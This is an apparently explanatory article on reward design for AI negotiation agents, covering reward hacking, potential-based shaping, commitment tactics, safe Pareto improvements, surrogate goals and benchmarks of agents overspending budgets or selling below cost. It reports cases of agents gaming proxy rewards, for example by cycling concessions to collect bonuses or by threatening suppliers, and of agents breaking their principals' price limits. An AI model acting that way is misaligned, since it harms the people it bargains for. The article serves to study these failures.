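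The consistency term could have had that effect. An agent loses 0.25 if it accepts a worse offer than one it turned down earlier. Suppose the $100 buyer refuses $80 and the seller's final offer is $92. Accepting earns the agent a share of 0.2 but loses it 0.25, so it walks away from an $8 gain because it scores 1.5 for doing so and 1.45 for accepting. It can avoid the penalty by never refusing an offer, which would make it an easy buyer to deal with. Only a training run without the consistency term would show how much this mattered.

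An agent can have a high deal rate and still get good terms. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament of five frontier models, o3 had both the highest deal rates (98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller) and the largest shares of the surplus (47.2% and 77.0%). As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and it then made larger concessions.

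### How far the evidence on loss-making deals goes

Against o3-mini, the 8B seller's loss-making deals fell from 16 in 400 to 1, then rose to 26. The rise from 1 to 26 is far too large to be chance, although the difference between 16 and 26 could be. The 14B seller made at most one loss-making deal in 400 at every stage, even though its reward had the same gap. When a reward scores two outcomes equally, the agent's choice between them depends on its other habits. The smaller model may have carried over a habit of closing deals from scenarios where closing earned a reward.

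Even without any such training, models can agree to deals that lose money. In the tournament, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss to o3 in 11.5% of the scenarios where no good deal was possible. Nobody had trained it on this reward, so these losses were ordinary weak performance. Counting an agent's bad deals therefore can't establish drift without comparing the agent to one trained on a better reward.

Bergemann and colleagues haven't made that comparison. They describe the training as a pilot, with two model sizes, one training opponent and one algorithm. Besides the penalty for breaking the limit, they propose using a wider range of opponents and training in stages, so that the agent learns to respect its limit before it learns to increase its surplus.

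The size of the penalty matters mainly when the runs' other scores vary. Suppose seven of the eight runs walk away and one sells at a loss. Because GRPO divides by the spread, if the runs are otherwise identical, the loss-making run ends up about 2.6 standard deviations below the group's average whether the penalty is 0.1 or 1. But if the loss-making run also had tidier messages worth an extra 0.2, a penalty of 0.1 would leave it with the highest score in the group. The first three terms of this reward total at most 1.5, so any penalty above 1.5 makes every loss-making deal score below every walk-away.

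### Rewards with a quality threshold

A designer can also penalise deals that make a profit but aren't good enough. *The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous conference submission, sets a threshold *τ* for negotiations over several items. If *ρ* is the fraction of its best possible result that the agent achieves, the reward is

- *ρ*, if the deal reaches the threshold
- −*γ*, if the deal falls below it
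- 0, if there is no deal

The experiment compared two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both trained on a mixture of price haggling and item division. One copy's reward included the threshold, and the other's was surplus alone. In Deal or No Deal, the game with books, hats and balls, the threshold agent reached a deal in 78% of its negotiations, at 0.70 of the maximum, while the surplus agent reached one in 90%, at 0.55. Of the threshold agent's deals, 50% were Pareto-efficient, compared with 29% of the surplus agent's.

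The threshold agent's advantage shrinks if failed negotiations count as zero. From the wording, 0.70 and 0.55 appear to be averages over completed deals. If so, the threshold agent averaged about 0.55 per negotiation and the other agent about 0.50. In a job-interview game that neither had trained on, the same calculation gives 0.58 and 0.57. In dividing camping supplies, the threshold agent scored slightly lower, at 0.44 against 0.45. Each test had only 100 scenarios.

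The threshold agent had its largest lead when haggling over Amazon products, at 0.80 against 0.47, even though the threshold didn't apply there. *The Art of Saying No* suggests that a willingness to walk away, learned from dividing items, carried over to haggling over prices. Chance differences between two training runs could also explain some of the gap.

A threshold can itself cause drift. Suppose the $100 buyer has no alternative and its designer sets *τ* at 0.5. The agent then refuses every price above $80, including an $85 final offer that would leave the principal $15 better off.

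Even a threshold in the right place doesn't fully account for the principal's outside option. If another shop sells the item at $90, a threshold of 0.25 makes the agent correctly refuse anything above that price. But failed talks still score 0, so the agent is indifferent between an $85 offer and an even chance of $70 or no deal. Holding out would save the principal $5 on average, because it can still buy from the other shop if the talks fail. Measuring the surplus from the reservation price avoids this problem.

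### Bonuses for progress

Rewarding an agent only at the end of a negotiation slows learning, so a designer may add small bonuses along the way. Suppose a buyer agent gets 0.05 each time the seller lowers its price, for up to ten rounds. The bonuses can total 0.5, half of what the agent would earn by capturing the whole bargaining range.

An agent that buys the item for $70 after two concessions scores 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85. One that collects tiny concessions over ten rounds and pays $80 scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1. The second agent scores higher even though its principal pays $10 more.

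Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two similar failures in other tasks. An agent rewarded for balancing a bicycle may learn to ride in circles instead of heading for its destination, and a robot footballer given a bonus for getting the ball may keep touching it instead of scoring. A negotiation agent given a bonus for making concessions could raise its offer, withdraw the increase and raise it again.

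Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every situation the agent can be in. When the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s*′, the bonus is

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount the agent already applies to later rewards. Moving to a better situation earns a bonus, and moving back costs the same amount, apart from discounting, so going in circles gains nothing. A bonus of this form never changes which policy is best. Without further knowledge of how the environment works, no other form can guarantee that.

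For the $100 buyer, Φ could be the share of the surplus it would get at the seller's current asking price. With no discounting, a negotiation might go like this:

| Event | Asking price | Potential | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller opens | $100 | 0 | – |
| Seller comes down | $90 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Seller comes down again | $80 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Talks end, with or without a deal | – | 0 | −0.50 |

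The bonuses total zero, as they would for any other sequence of prices that started at $100. If the starting potential weren't zero, they would total the same fixed amount for every policy. The agent gets early feedback, but its total reward still depends only on the final result.

Without the last row, a failed negotiation in which the seller came down to $70 would earn 0.75, as much as buying the item at an asking price of $85. The agent would then have a new reason to push the seller so hard that the negotiation fails.

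This method may also do nothing for the language-model agents described so far, because they are trained only on each run's total reward. All eight runs of a scenario start from the same situation, so correctly designed bonuses add the same amount to each total, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average. To benefit from the bonuses, the designer needs an algorithm that credits each turn separately.

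Mannion, Devlin and colleagues extend reward shaping to problems with several objectives in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Adding a fixed amount to one objective doesn't change which outcome a weighted sum prefers, but it can under other rules for combining objectives. If the shaping bonuses lower the buyer's recorded gain by $10 before the software calculates the Nash product, the product becomes (*x* − 10)(40 − *x*), where *x* is the buyer's share in dollars, and the preferred share rises from $20 to $25. Applying the rule first and adding the bonuses afterwards avoids this shift.

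### Bonuses when both sides are learning

If the counterpart is also learning, there may be no single best policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based bonuses don't change the Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. But the bonuses can affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

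They demonstrated this with a game for two agents. The first agent chooses either a safe reward of 9 or a second stage, in which the agents earn 10 if they make the same choice and lose 10 if they don't. The researchers repeated each version 100 times:

| Bonus | Result after training |
|---|---|
| None | Earned 10 in 72% of cases |
| Potential-based, encouraging matching choices | Earned 10 in 100% of cases |
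| Potential-based, encouraging mismatched choices | Settled on the safe reward of 9 |
| Not potential-based, encouraging mismatched choices | Learned to mismatch and lose 10 |

The last bonus gave the agents 30 for mismatching, more than the 10 they lost. The third bonus was also badly designed, but its form meant that mismatching still wasn't worthwhile.

A bargaining problem can have many equilibria. In a Nash demand game over the $40 surplus, any two claims that add up to $40 form an equilibrium, because a player who claimed more would break the deal and one who claimed less would give money away. A potential-based bonus could therefore move two learning agents from an even split to one in which the buyer gets $10, without contradicting the theorem. Training against a fixed opponent avoids this problem because the original single-agent result then applies.

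### A negotiator with five rewards per turn

Per-turn rewards can become complicated. In *AI for Business*, a student project at Arizona State University, Bansal, Breisch and Nguyen (2026) trained an agent to divide food, water and firewood with another model. In the final stage of training, the reward for each turn was a weighted sum of scores for format (weight 0.5), length (0.2), a language-model judge's opinion (0.5), points (2.5) and strategic talk (1.0).

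When the agent proposed or accepted a division, the points score was twice the fraction of the maximum points it would get, minus 0.5. Walking away scored −1. These numbers have two odd consequences:

| Action | Points score | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Propose taking everything | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Accept half the maximum points | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Accept nothing at all | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Walk away | −1 | −2.5 |

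The agent gets the highest score for demanding everything, whether or not the other side agrees. Accepting a worthless division scores higher than walking away, although the principal gets nothing from the negotiation either way. If the principal could get anything elsewhere, accepting would leave them worse off than walking away.

In practice, training changed little. In 200 negotiations, the trained agent reached a deal 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the untrained model, and averaged 17.90 points instead of 17.59. Against opponents instructed to be uncompromising, it reached a deal slightly more often than the untrained model (79.7% compared with 76.0%) but averaged fewer points (17.51 compared with 18.13). The penalty for walking away could teach an agent to behave this way, but with only about 50 negotiations against each type of opponent, the differences could easily be due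 to chance.

### Preferences the principal doesn't have

Fairness and risk terms cause drift when a designer adds them without asking the principal. A buyer whose Fehr-Schmidt weight *a* is 0.75 refuses any deal that leaves it less than $12 of the $40, even if its principal would gladly take $5. An agent trained to be cautious about every purchase costs a firm that makes 1,000 purchases about $1,500 in total.

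Fairness and risk terms can enter a reward by accident. A company that sells the same negotiation agent to thousands of customers may choose one fairness weight for all of them. An engineer may rescale the money term, or replace a linear reward with a curved one to make training easier, without noticing that this changes the agent's attitude to fairness or risk.

Leaving out a preference that the principal has causes the same kind of loss. If the principal has a fairness weight of 0.3, then in the example that opened this section, offering $65 is worth 14.3 to the principal and offering $80 is worth 16. An agent trained on money alone offers $65, so it drifts from the principal's interests and the principal loses 1.7 in value per negotiation.

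### Interests left out of the reward

Most omissions from a reward function are harder to spot than a missing fairness weight. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the problem to incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have long studied. An employer would like a contract that specifies the right conduct in every possible situation, which *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls a complete contingent contract. Real contracts are almost always incomplete, and a reward function is incomplete in the same way.

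Suppose the seller offers the $100 buyer's agent $5 off in return for the principal's phone number and permission to pass it on to advertisers. Agreeing raises the agent's reward by 0.125, even though the principal might have refused, because the designer left privacy out of the reward. The designer could add a penalty for sharing phone numbers, but another seller could then ask for something else the reward omits, such as a glowing review.

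Employment contracts work despite their gaps because norms and laws outside the document help fill them. A human buyer knows that the employer wouldn't want them to deceive a supplier or sell a customer's details, and that a court or a colleague might object. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that can similarly use the surrounding norms to interpret an incomplete instruction.

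The comparison with employees has limits. Employees care about things besides their bonus, so a firm can make price less important to them by paying a smaller bonus for savings. But halving the whole reward has almost no effect on an agent trained with GRPO, because the algorithm divides rewards by their spread. The closest equivalent to a smaller bonus is a penalty for moving too far from the model's behaviour at the start of reinforcement learning, which can preserve some of that behaviour. Bergemann and colleagues used such a penalty and made it ten times stronger for the 8B model than for the 14B model. The 8B seller still went back to making deals at a loss, so the penalty is no substitute for putting the principal's limit in the reward.

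### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define this kind of failure in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking occurs when training on an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor results on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward.

A designer might hope to get an unhackable proxy by leaving things out or ignoring small differences. Suppose a buyer can deal with its regular supplier in three ways:

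| Style | Saving | Goodwill lost | Principal's utility | Simplified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | $20 | $0 | $20 | 20 |
| Firm | $30 | $5 | $25 | 30 |
| Threatening | $32 | $10 | $22 | 30 |

If the agent is rewarded for the saving, switching from firmness to threats raises its reward by $2 but lowers the principal's utility by $3, so the reward is hackable. The simplified reward in the last column treats the two hard styles as equal. This reward is safe as long as the agent always uses one style, because every change that increases it also helps the principal.

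The simplified reward stops being safe if the agent can mix styles. An agent that is firm 90% of the time and friendly 10% of the time averages 29 on the simplified reward and gives its principal a utility of $24.50. An agent that always threatens averages 30, but its principal's utility is only $22. Skalse and colleagues prove that when agents can randomise freely, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. They find useful unhackable proxies when the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies, which is one argument for blocking threats outright.

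By this standard, nearly every reward in the negotiation experiments is hackable, so the label doesn't help a designer choose between them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, which applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as the agent's behaviour before training. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did.

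Suppose the untrained agent is friendly and training on savings teaches it to threaten. The principal's utility rises from $20 to $22, so this isn't reward hacking under the later definition. The agent has still drifted by $3, because a firm agent would have achieved $25. If threats cost $15 in goodwill, utility would fall to $17, which is less than before training. A designer who only checks whether training improved on the original model would catch this loss but miss the $3 drift in the first case.

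### When a fairness term isn't drift

Under this way of counting, whether a dollar given to the seller is drift depends on what the principal wants. If a principal has chosen to pay more so that a small supplier does well, an agent that pays more is doing its job, and the smaller saving doesn't lower the principal's utility.

When a law limits what the principal can do, drift should be measured against the best lawful policy, since the principal may have to follow a rule it dislikes. Suppose a regulation requires the buyer to pay at least $66 for the item that costs the seller $60. If the seller would accept $66, the extra $6 is the cost of the law. An agent that pays $75 drifts by $9, and one that pays $60 breaks the law, even if its principal prefers the lower price.

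A fairness term that the software vendor chose may be good for suppliers, and even for society, but the customer pays for it. In the opening example, the $80 offer leaves the two sides together better off but costs a money-minded buyer $3.25, so the agent has still drifted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define alignment more broadly, to include the values of other people the agent affects. Under their definition, an agent could serve its principal perfectly and still be misaligned because of how it treats the seller.

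The principal therefore has to record its preferences before training starts. Otherwise, a firm that discovers its agent has been paying $80 could always decide that it had wanted to be generous, and no result would count as drift.

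## When a reward unlike the principal's preferences serves the principal

Drift is harder to measure when the counterpart's behavior depends on the agent's reward. For example, a seller who knows that a buyer will refuse a bad offer may make a better one. Economists have argued since the 1950s that a principal can therefore gain by sending a delegate with different preferences.

### A seller with one final offer

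Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and can't buy it elsewhere. The seller, whose cost is $60, can make one final offer to the buyer's agent. An agent rewarded only for financial gain accepts any price below $100. A seller who knows this asks for $99, so the principal (the buyer) gains $1 and the seller gains $39.

Now suppose the agent has the Fehr-Schmidt preference with *a* at 0.75, which makes it refuse any share below $12. If the seller knows this, the seller can charge at most $88. The principal then gains $12 instead of $1, even though it doesn't mind unequal payoffs and would have accepted a price of $99.

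Inequity aversion can't push the price below $80, because the agent's minimum share never exceeds half the surplus, however large *a* is. A plain price limit can push it lower. If the agent refused to pay more than $61, the seller would have to choose between gaining $1 and gaining nothing.

However, a fixed limit doesn't adapt to the seller's cost. If the cost is $90, an agent with a limit of $88 can't buy the item. The inequity-averse agent accepts any price that leaves it at least 30% of the surplus, so it would pay up to $97. But it has to know the cost, which the seller has a reason to exaggerate.

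### Schelling's house buyer

The argument goes back to *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. If the seller can see the bet, she has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

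Schelling describes two ways an agent can do the same job. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and that the other side can see. For example, a board of directors might authorise a purchase at $16,000 and then be unable to meet again for several months. The principal can also use an agent with its own incentives. A motorist's threat to sue over an accident may not be believable, but an insurance company's is, because the company has to protect its reputation for later claims.

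The designer of a trained negotiation agent can either put the limit in the software that carries out purchases or use a reward that makes the agent prefer no deal to a bad one.

### Managers paid for something other than profit

In the 1980s, economists applied this idea to firms. John Vickers (1985) studied owners who pay their managers partly for output, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied pay based on profit and sales revenue. In both cases, an owner who cares only about profit can earn more by hiring a manager who cares about something else.

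Suppose firms A and B make the same product for $40 a unit, and the market price is $100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each manager chooses how much to produce, knowing how the other is paid. The owners can lower basic salaries to offset any bonuses, so the table leaves out managers' pay:

| Bonus per unit sold | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
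| None | 20 | 20 | $60 | $400 | $400 |
| $15 for A's manager | 30 | 15 | $55 | $450 | $225 |
| $12 for both managers | 24 | 24 | $52 | $288 | $288 |

A's bonus works because B's manager expects A to produce more and so reduces B's output. But B's owner can offer a bonus too. When both owners choose the bonus that is best for their own firm, both earn less than they would have without bonuses.

The useful distortion also depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms selling different products compete on price, owners should discourage managers from chasing sales rather than encourage it. They also found that uncertainty about costs makes departing from profit less worthwhile. A designer therefore can't assume that a tougher agent, or a more generous one, will help in every market.

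A reward that commits the agent must also teach it to bargain. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* describes a contract that has to both motivate the delegate and gain an advantage over the other party. If the $100 buyer's agent earned 1 for any price up to $88 and 0 otherwise, it would have no reason to seek a price below $88. Rewarding each dollar saved and blocking purchases above $88 would motivate the agent to bargain while keeping it committed to the limit.

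### The seller has to know

If the seller doesn't know about the agent's preference, it asks for $99, the agent refuses, and the principal loses $1. If the seller asks for $90 instead, the principal loses $10. A hidden preference can only lose deals at this stage, because it can't influence an offer the seller has already made.

Asking for $88 always earns the seller $28, while asking for $99 earns it $39 if the agent accepts and nothing if the agent refuses. The seller should therefore ask for $88 if it thinks there is more than about a 28% chance that the agent will refuse $99.

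Only some sellers will know about the preference. Suppose the informed sellers ask a money-only agent for $99 and the inequity-averse agent for $88, while the uninformed sellers ask both agents for $90. The inequity-averse agent earns more on average than the money-only agent only if at least 48% of sellers are informed.

Sellers are hard to inform because they can't see an agent's reward. The principal could announce it, but any principal could make the same announcement about an ordinary agent. A record of past refusals is better evidence. Schelling notes that a negotiator can stake a reputation on a commitment only if others can see both the initial offer and the final result; in private price negotiations, they usually can't see either.

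Promises about conduct are easier to check than promises about preferences. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments, such as a promise not to take certain actions, that the other players can tell have been broken by watching the game. A buyer's promise never to pay more than $88 is one such commitment if its purchases are public.

If sellers can't tell agents apart, principals can also benefit from other people's commitments. Once 30% of buyers' agents refuse $99, sellers do best by offering $88 to everyone. An ordinary agent, which would have accepted $99, gets the same price and can still make a deal when a seller asks for more by mistake. Each principal would then prefer an ordinary agent, but if they all switched, the price would go back to $99.

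### The refusal has to be final

After the agent turns down $95, the seller can write to the principal and ask whether they still want the item. The principal would gain $5 by buying it at that price. If the seller expects this to work, it has no reason to offer $88.

Schelling identifies a similar weakness in the house buyer's bet. The third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer them a small sum to cancel the bet. She can then negotiate with the buyer as before. The bet works only if the third party is hard to reach or refuses on principle to renegotiate.

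For a negotiation agent, this means the principal must give up the ability to intervene, at least until the talks end. An override would weaken the commitment, but without one the principal can't stop an agent that has misunderstood its task.

A language model can also undermine the commitment by itself. Hua and colleagues found that friendly models may concede as soon as the other side resists, so a seller has little reason to believe such a model will hold to $88. A limit in the purchasing software is more convincing because the seller can't change it by arguing.

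### The seller has to be able to respond

A shop with a fixed price of $90 won't lower it for one agent that refuses to pay more than $88, so the principal loses a $10 gain. The same is true of a seller whose cost is $89, or one whose own software can't use its information about the buyer. Schelling also mentions a seller so angry at the buyer's tactic that she withholds the house out of spite.

A designer can use different rewards for different kinds of counterpart. The agent might refuse bad final offers from a wholesaler that sets a new price for each customer, but accept any worthwhile price from a shop.

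### When both sides commit

The seller can commit too. Suppose each principal chooses either a firm agent or a flexible one. A firm buyer's agent pays no more than $70, and a firm seller's agent accepts no less than $90. Two flexible agents agree on $80. The gains are:

| | Flexible seller | Firm seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible buyer** | Buyer $20, seller $20 | Buyer $10, seller $30 |
| **Firm buyer** | Buyer $30, seller $10 | No deal |

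A firm agent is the better choice if the other side is less than 50% likely to be firm. If each side is firm exactly half the time, neither can gain by changing its choice. But a quarter of negotiations then fail, and each side averages $15 instead of the $20 each that two flexible agents would get.

Committing first helps only if the other side finds out before it commits too. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter and are bound as soon as they sign. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and if their demands are incompatible, there is no sale. Two companies are in much the same position if each releases a firm agent before learning about the other's.

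In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta models bargainers who incur a penalty if they back down from their demands. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, although the model also allows equilibria with delay. Being able to back down can save a deal when both sides have asked for too much, but if the penalty is small, the original demand has little effect.

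### Learning agents that refused low offers

*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) gives an example of refusals that led to better offers. Two small neural networks had 20 rounds to agree on how to divide three issues, each of which could be split in any proportion. One side valued the issues at 1, 2 and 3 points and the other at 3, 2 and 1, so each could get at most 6. The deal with the highest Nash product gave each side 4. Each side's reward was its own points, or −1 if they failed to agree.

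In one experiment, a network that made offers (the proposer) trained with another that accepted or refused them (the responder). At first the proposer got more points, because the responder accepted any offer that gave it something. Around training epoch 1600, the responder began to force negotiations to end without a deal, and both rewards fell to −1. The proposer then started to offer more.

Chang also tested a simpler game in which the proposer could offer either half of a sum or 10% of it. The sum grew by 30% each round, and the networks learned to wait until close to the deadline. By the last round, the proposer offered an even split 53% of the time and the low amount the rest of the time. A responder maximizing only that round's reward would have accepted 10%, since it would have lost a point by failing to agree.

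Chang calls these refusals "non-credible threats" because carrying them out hurts the side that makes them. The threats could still work because the same two networks played each other thousands of times. The proposer learned from experience that low offers might fail, even though neither network had announced a commitment.

This supports the idea that a counterpart who learns to expect refusals will make better offers. It doesn't show that a principal should give an agent different preferences, because the study had no principals and each network's reward was its own points. Chang tested only one pair of preferences and acknowledges this as a weakness.

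The refusals may not have been strategic, either. In Chang's earlier tests against programmed opponents, a network learned to wait for better offers and sometimes waited past the deadline. The accepting network could have made the same mistake in self-play, and the proposer would still have learned to offer more.

Chang compares the result with evolutionary simulations by Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), which tested the role of knowledge more directly. When players couldn't see how others had responded to past offers, those who made low offers and accepted anything took over the population. When they could see those responses, players who made fair offers and refused low ones took over.

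These results also show why the training opponent matters. If a fixed seller always makes a final offer of $99, accepting earns the agent $1 more than refusing, so an agent trained on money alone learns to accept. Such an agent can learn to refuse only if the seller changes its later offers in response. Otherwise, the designer has to make the agent refuse through the reward or a fixed price limit.

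### Safe Pareto improvements

The commitments described so far help one principal at the other's expense. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to the agents' objectives that make neither principal worse off. A safe Pareto improvement must guarantee this without anyone having to predict how the agents will bargain.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. If both claim it by sending armies, each country loses 3 points in the war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only unarmed leaders, but to treat a clash as if each country still lost 3 points. The commissions face the same choices as before, so they should make the same claims, but a clash now leaves each country with 1 point instead of −3.

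The $100 buyer and the seller could similarly have the software complete the sale at $80 whenever two firm agents fail to agree, while still giving both agents the reward for no deal. The agents have no reason to bargain differently, so negotiations that would have succeeded end at the same price as before. Those that would have failed now earn each principal $20.

The agents' rewards have to differ from their principals' gains for this to be safe. If the agents also valued a clash at $20, each would always do better by being firm, and every sale would end at $80. A buyer who had expected to pay $70 most of the time would be worse off. For the same reason, the principals can't just agree on $80 at the start. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that the two sides may disagree about what would happen without an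 agreement, and that each has a reason to claim it would have done well.

Oesterheld and Conitzer require the instructions to be public and binding, and each side's instructions to apply only if the other side adopts its own. Suppose the buyer secretly told its agent that a clash was worth $20. The buyer's agent would always be firm, and the seller's agent would give in and sell for $70 once it learned to expect this.

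The method also assumes that agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, whose answers can depend on how a game is worded.

Later work changes what the principals can agree to do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies "renegotiation", in which the agents' programs replace a failed outcome with one that is better for both sides, much as the $80 rule does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players pay each other and found that this made safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games.

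### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested a related idea on language models. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking a business unless it leaves the local market. The owner could give their agent a surrogate goal by making it care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the adverts. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the business is unharmed.

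This requires the agent to respond to both threats the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly money-burning threat, and sampled 20 responses to each. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on example responses made its responses to the two threats most similar. A method with three separate prompts came a close second. It detected a money-burning threat, translated it into the ordinary one, and then asked the model to respond without mentioning the surrogate goal. Explaining the goal in one prompt worked much worse.

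They also checked whether the new goal affected other decisions. A poorly implemented surrogate goal might, for example, lead an agent to spend its principal's money to stop an art installation from burning banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios where someone might burn money without making a threat, the three-prompt method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

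The models are now old, and the experiment tested only how the agent responded to threats, without rivals who could choose which threat to make. A rival has a reason to threaten to burn money instead only if it believes the agent cares about that as much as the adverts. Even then, the rival would be indifferent between the two threats, so the principal might also need the agent to be slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one.

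### Deliberate and accidental differences

Two firms could use identical agents that refuse any share below $12, and only one firm might benefit. The first firm chose the limit because it buys from wholesalers that set a new price for each customer. It publishes its purchases, prevents its staff from overriding the agent during talks, and has found that the wholesalers make better offers as a result. The second firm got the limit by accident when its software vendor included a fairness term. The sellers it buys from don't know about the limit, so the firm only loses deals.

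Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone used such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. A firm that records its preferences before training should therefore also record which counterparts will know about the limit and how much it expects to gain from them.

When the firm later measures the agent's drift, the test has to include sellers who know about the limit and can change their offers. If every seller in the test asks for $90 regardless, the agent that refuses to pay more than $88 will always look worse than one trained on money alone, even if it would earn more from the wholesalers. The test also has to include sellers who don't know about the limit, in the proportion the firm expects to meet, because the agent loses deals with them by keeping to the limit.

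## Testing an agent against what its principal wants

Before a firm lets an agent negotiate for other people, it needs better evidence than a high training reward. The firm should score the agent's results by the principal's utility, test it on negotiations that should end without a deal, vary the opponents and the weights, and read what the agent wrote.

### Score results by the principal's utility

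The firm should score every negotiation with the utility function that the principal recorded before training, counting each failure to agree at the value of the outside option.

The firm should also separately report the money gained, the deal rate, the counterpart's gain and the spread of results (such as the average of the worst 10%), because a single average can hide a problem in any of them. Delay may matter too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, reports the agreement rate, the number of rounds, and the share of the possible surplus before and after a discount for delay.

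Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* shows how little we can learn from an agent's completion rate. In its marketplace task, a buying agent has a private maximum price, and the seller always opens above it. In its calendar task, an assistant arranges a meeting with someone whose preferences are the reverse of its user's, and at least three slots are free on both calendars. A result scores 1 if it is the best available for the user and 0 if it is the best for the counterpart. Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with Gemini 3 Flash always playing the counterpart.

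All four models completed nearly every task. In the marketplace, they scored at or near 0, meaning their users paid at or close to the most they were willing to pay. In the calendar task, they averaged below 0.5.

Microsoft also compared each of the agent's decisions with what a simple program would have chosen. The program gathers information first, opens with its user's favourite option and concedes only when better options have run out. GPT-4.1 did poorly on both this measure and the outcome in 95% of marketplace tasks. The other three models did well on this measure but still got poor outcomes in about 90%. Scoring the process separately from the outcome helps a developer decide what to fix, but the process score depends on Microsoft's idea of good bargaining, so it shouldn't outweigh the outcome.

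*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each. When a deal was possible, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the time and captured 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% of the time and captured 69%. A simple program that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer captured 39% of the surplus, twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. Such a program is a useful baseline because an agent that can't beat it isn't worth deploying.

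### Include cases where the agent should walk away

The test needs some sellers whose costs are above the buyer's budget, as in the no-good-deal scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues used, and others whose costs are within the budget but above the price at another shop. Some cases should also combine a good outside option with a seller who can beat it, to check whether the agent uses its strong position to ask for more.

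Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested what agents do when the buyer has too little money. Nine models bought and sold 50 real products, drawn from a set of electronics, vehicles and homes, and each model played both roles against every model. The buyer's budget ranged from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the seller's wholesale cost, where no deal could suit both sides. The table shows the overall violation rates for six of the models:

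| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

No model went over budget when it could afford the retail price, so a test with only generous budgets would have missed all of the over-budget purchases. Even o3, the strongest negotiator overall, overspent. Some of the violations may be measurement errors, because GPT-4o read the conversations to determine the price and whether the buyer had accepted.

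Newer models did better in TERMS-Bench. Each faced 600 cases in which no good deal was possible. Of the 13 models, 12 made no deals in these cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. An agent can still offer more than its limit without closing a deal, if the counterpart wants even more. GLM-5.1 made no bad deals in these cases, but 1.33% of its 1,800 negotiations contained a serious violation, a category that includes offers beyond its own limit. A test should count such offers, because another seller might accept them.

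Neither study varied the outside option. Zhang and colleagues set it to zero for both sides, and Zhu and colleagues gave the buyer only a budget. An agent could pass both tests and still pay more than another shop charges.

### How many cases are enough

If an agent breaks its limit at a true rate of *v*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent cases is (1 − *v*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence, which is approximately

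*v* = 3/*n*

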